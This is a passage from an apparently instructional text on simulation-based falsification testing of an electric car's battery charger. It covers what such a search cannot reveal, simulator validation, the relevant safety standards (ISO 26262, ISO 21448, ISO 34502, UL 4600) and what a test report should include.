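The intervals for the rpm and 35 mph limits are too high instead. Under Ernst's definition, a configuration counts as violating when a chosen quantile of its predicted score is below zero. If that quantile is pessimistic, the volume includes configurations whose predicted scores are merely uncertain. With many parameters and only 2,000 runs, there would be plenty of these.

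Only the fourth-gear interval is comfortably consistent with the random runs, so the competition intervals should not go into a safety case as bounds on the failing share. The map of boxes can still help testers decide where to test next, and a separate random sample can supply the bound.

### What the search cannot reach

A search cannot go beyond the parameters, simulator and requirements that the engineer gave it. Neurohr and colleagues list 16 considerations that need evidence before scenario-based testing can support the approval of an automated vehicle. Most of them concern work before or after the search. Several apply just as well to the charger:

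| What needs evidence | Possible gap for the charger |
|---|---|
| The test covers all relevant influences | Internal resistance rises as a battery ages, but every run uses a healthy battery |
| Excluded conditions have a justification | The range stops at 40 °C, but a closed garage can be hotter |
| The requirements are correct, complete, consistent and valid | Neither requirement protects a cold battery, although fast charging in the cold can damage lithium-ion cells |
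| Data on real use are representative | Temperatures recorded in northern Germany say little about southern Spain |
| The models and their interactions are valid | The model has one temperature for the whole battery, but some cells run hotter than others |
| The process adapts to changes in the world | A new charging station could offer more than 100 A |

More simulation within the same set-up will not close any of these gaps. For example, if an old battery has 30% more internal resistance, the same current produces 30% more heat. Runs that peaked at 48 °C with a healthy battery might break the limit with an old one, but the search would never show it. An engineer can add resistance as a third parameter. Finding influences that nobody has thought of requires other sources, such as hazard analysis, bench tests and reports from cars in use. Neurohr and colleagues consider monitoring after release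 unavoidable for automated vehicles because new kinds of vehicle and new traffic rules will appear, and human drivers may change their behaviour around automated cars.

Requirements can also conflict with each other. If no charging current could satisfy both the deadline and the temperature limit at 40 °C, the search would keep returning violations that no change to the controller could remove.

Validating the simulator should give the engineer a usable error bound. Suppose bench tests show that the simulated peak temperature is within 2 °C of the measured one. A simulated peak of 50 °C could then be 52 °C in the real battery, so only runs that peak at or below 49 °C count as clear passes. The 2 °C bound holds only for conditions like those on the bench. If all the bench tests took place at 20 °C, they are poor evidence of the simulator's accuracy in the hot conditions where the charger fails.

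Combining many test results into one statement also needs care. Neurohr and colleagues note that a simple success ratio may be adequate for a comfort function but unsuitable for a safety goal. A figure such as "99.3% of runs passed" does not show how badly the other runs failed, and it gives a condition that occurs once a decade the same weight as one that occurs every summer. A statement for a safety case should report severity and frequency separately.

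### What the standards ask for

The main functional-safety standard for a car's battery charger is ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function is inadequate in some situations. Neurohr and colleagues discuss the 2019 version of ISO 21448, a preliminary specification that became a full standard in 2022.

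ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk meets criteria set in advance. Falsification is well suited to the search, since each violation it finds turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. It doesn't by itself show that few unknown ones remain. Showing that requires random samples from realistic conditions, road or field data, or both.

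Two other standards cover automated driving rather than chargers. ISO 34502, from 2022, sets out a scenario-based safety evaluation for limited-access highways. It focuses on reasonably foreseeable and preventable risks, so an engineer has to show whether a scenario that violates a requirement involves such a risk. UL 4600, first published in 2020 and in its third edition by 2023, requires a complete safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, as well as independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a test method, so the developer has to argue that falsification is suitable and state what it doesn't cover.

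Standards bodies revise these documents, so a safety case should name the edition it follows. Compliance depends on the whole argument, and the search result is only one piece of evidence in it, whether or not the search finds a violation.

### What to put in the test report

A reader of the report should be able to repeat the search and see how far its result extends. The report should therefore include:

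- the versions of the system, simulator and monitor, the simulator's time step, and the evidence that the simulator is accurate in the tested conditions;
- each requirement in words and as a formula, with the score, its thresholds and the rule for combining scores;
- every parameter with its range, every condition that stayed fixed, and the format of inputs that varied over time;
- the search method, its settings and random seeds, the budget and the stopping rule, including for searches that the team abandoned;
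- the number of runs in which each conditional requirement actually applied;
- each group of violations with one simplified example, its replay results and the change that followed;
- the result of a separate random sample, with its distribution and a confidence bound;
- the hazards and influences that the test left out, and where else the safety case deals with them.

A safety case should state a result together with the conditions tested and the limits of the study. For the charger study, a suitable summary would be: "In simulations of a healthy, initially empty battery at 20 °C, 147 of 20,000 uniformly random combinations of ambient temperature (−5 to 40 °C) and available current (10 to 100 A) reached the violation threshold. The violations lie where both values are high. The study does not estimate how often drivers charge in those conditions or cover aged or damaged batteries." "The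 charger passed 99.3% of tests" would be a poor summary because it omits the conditions and the limits.
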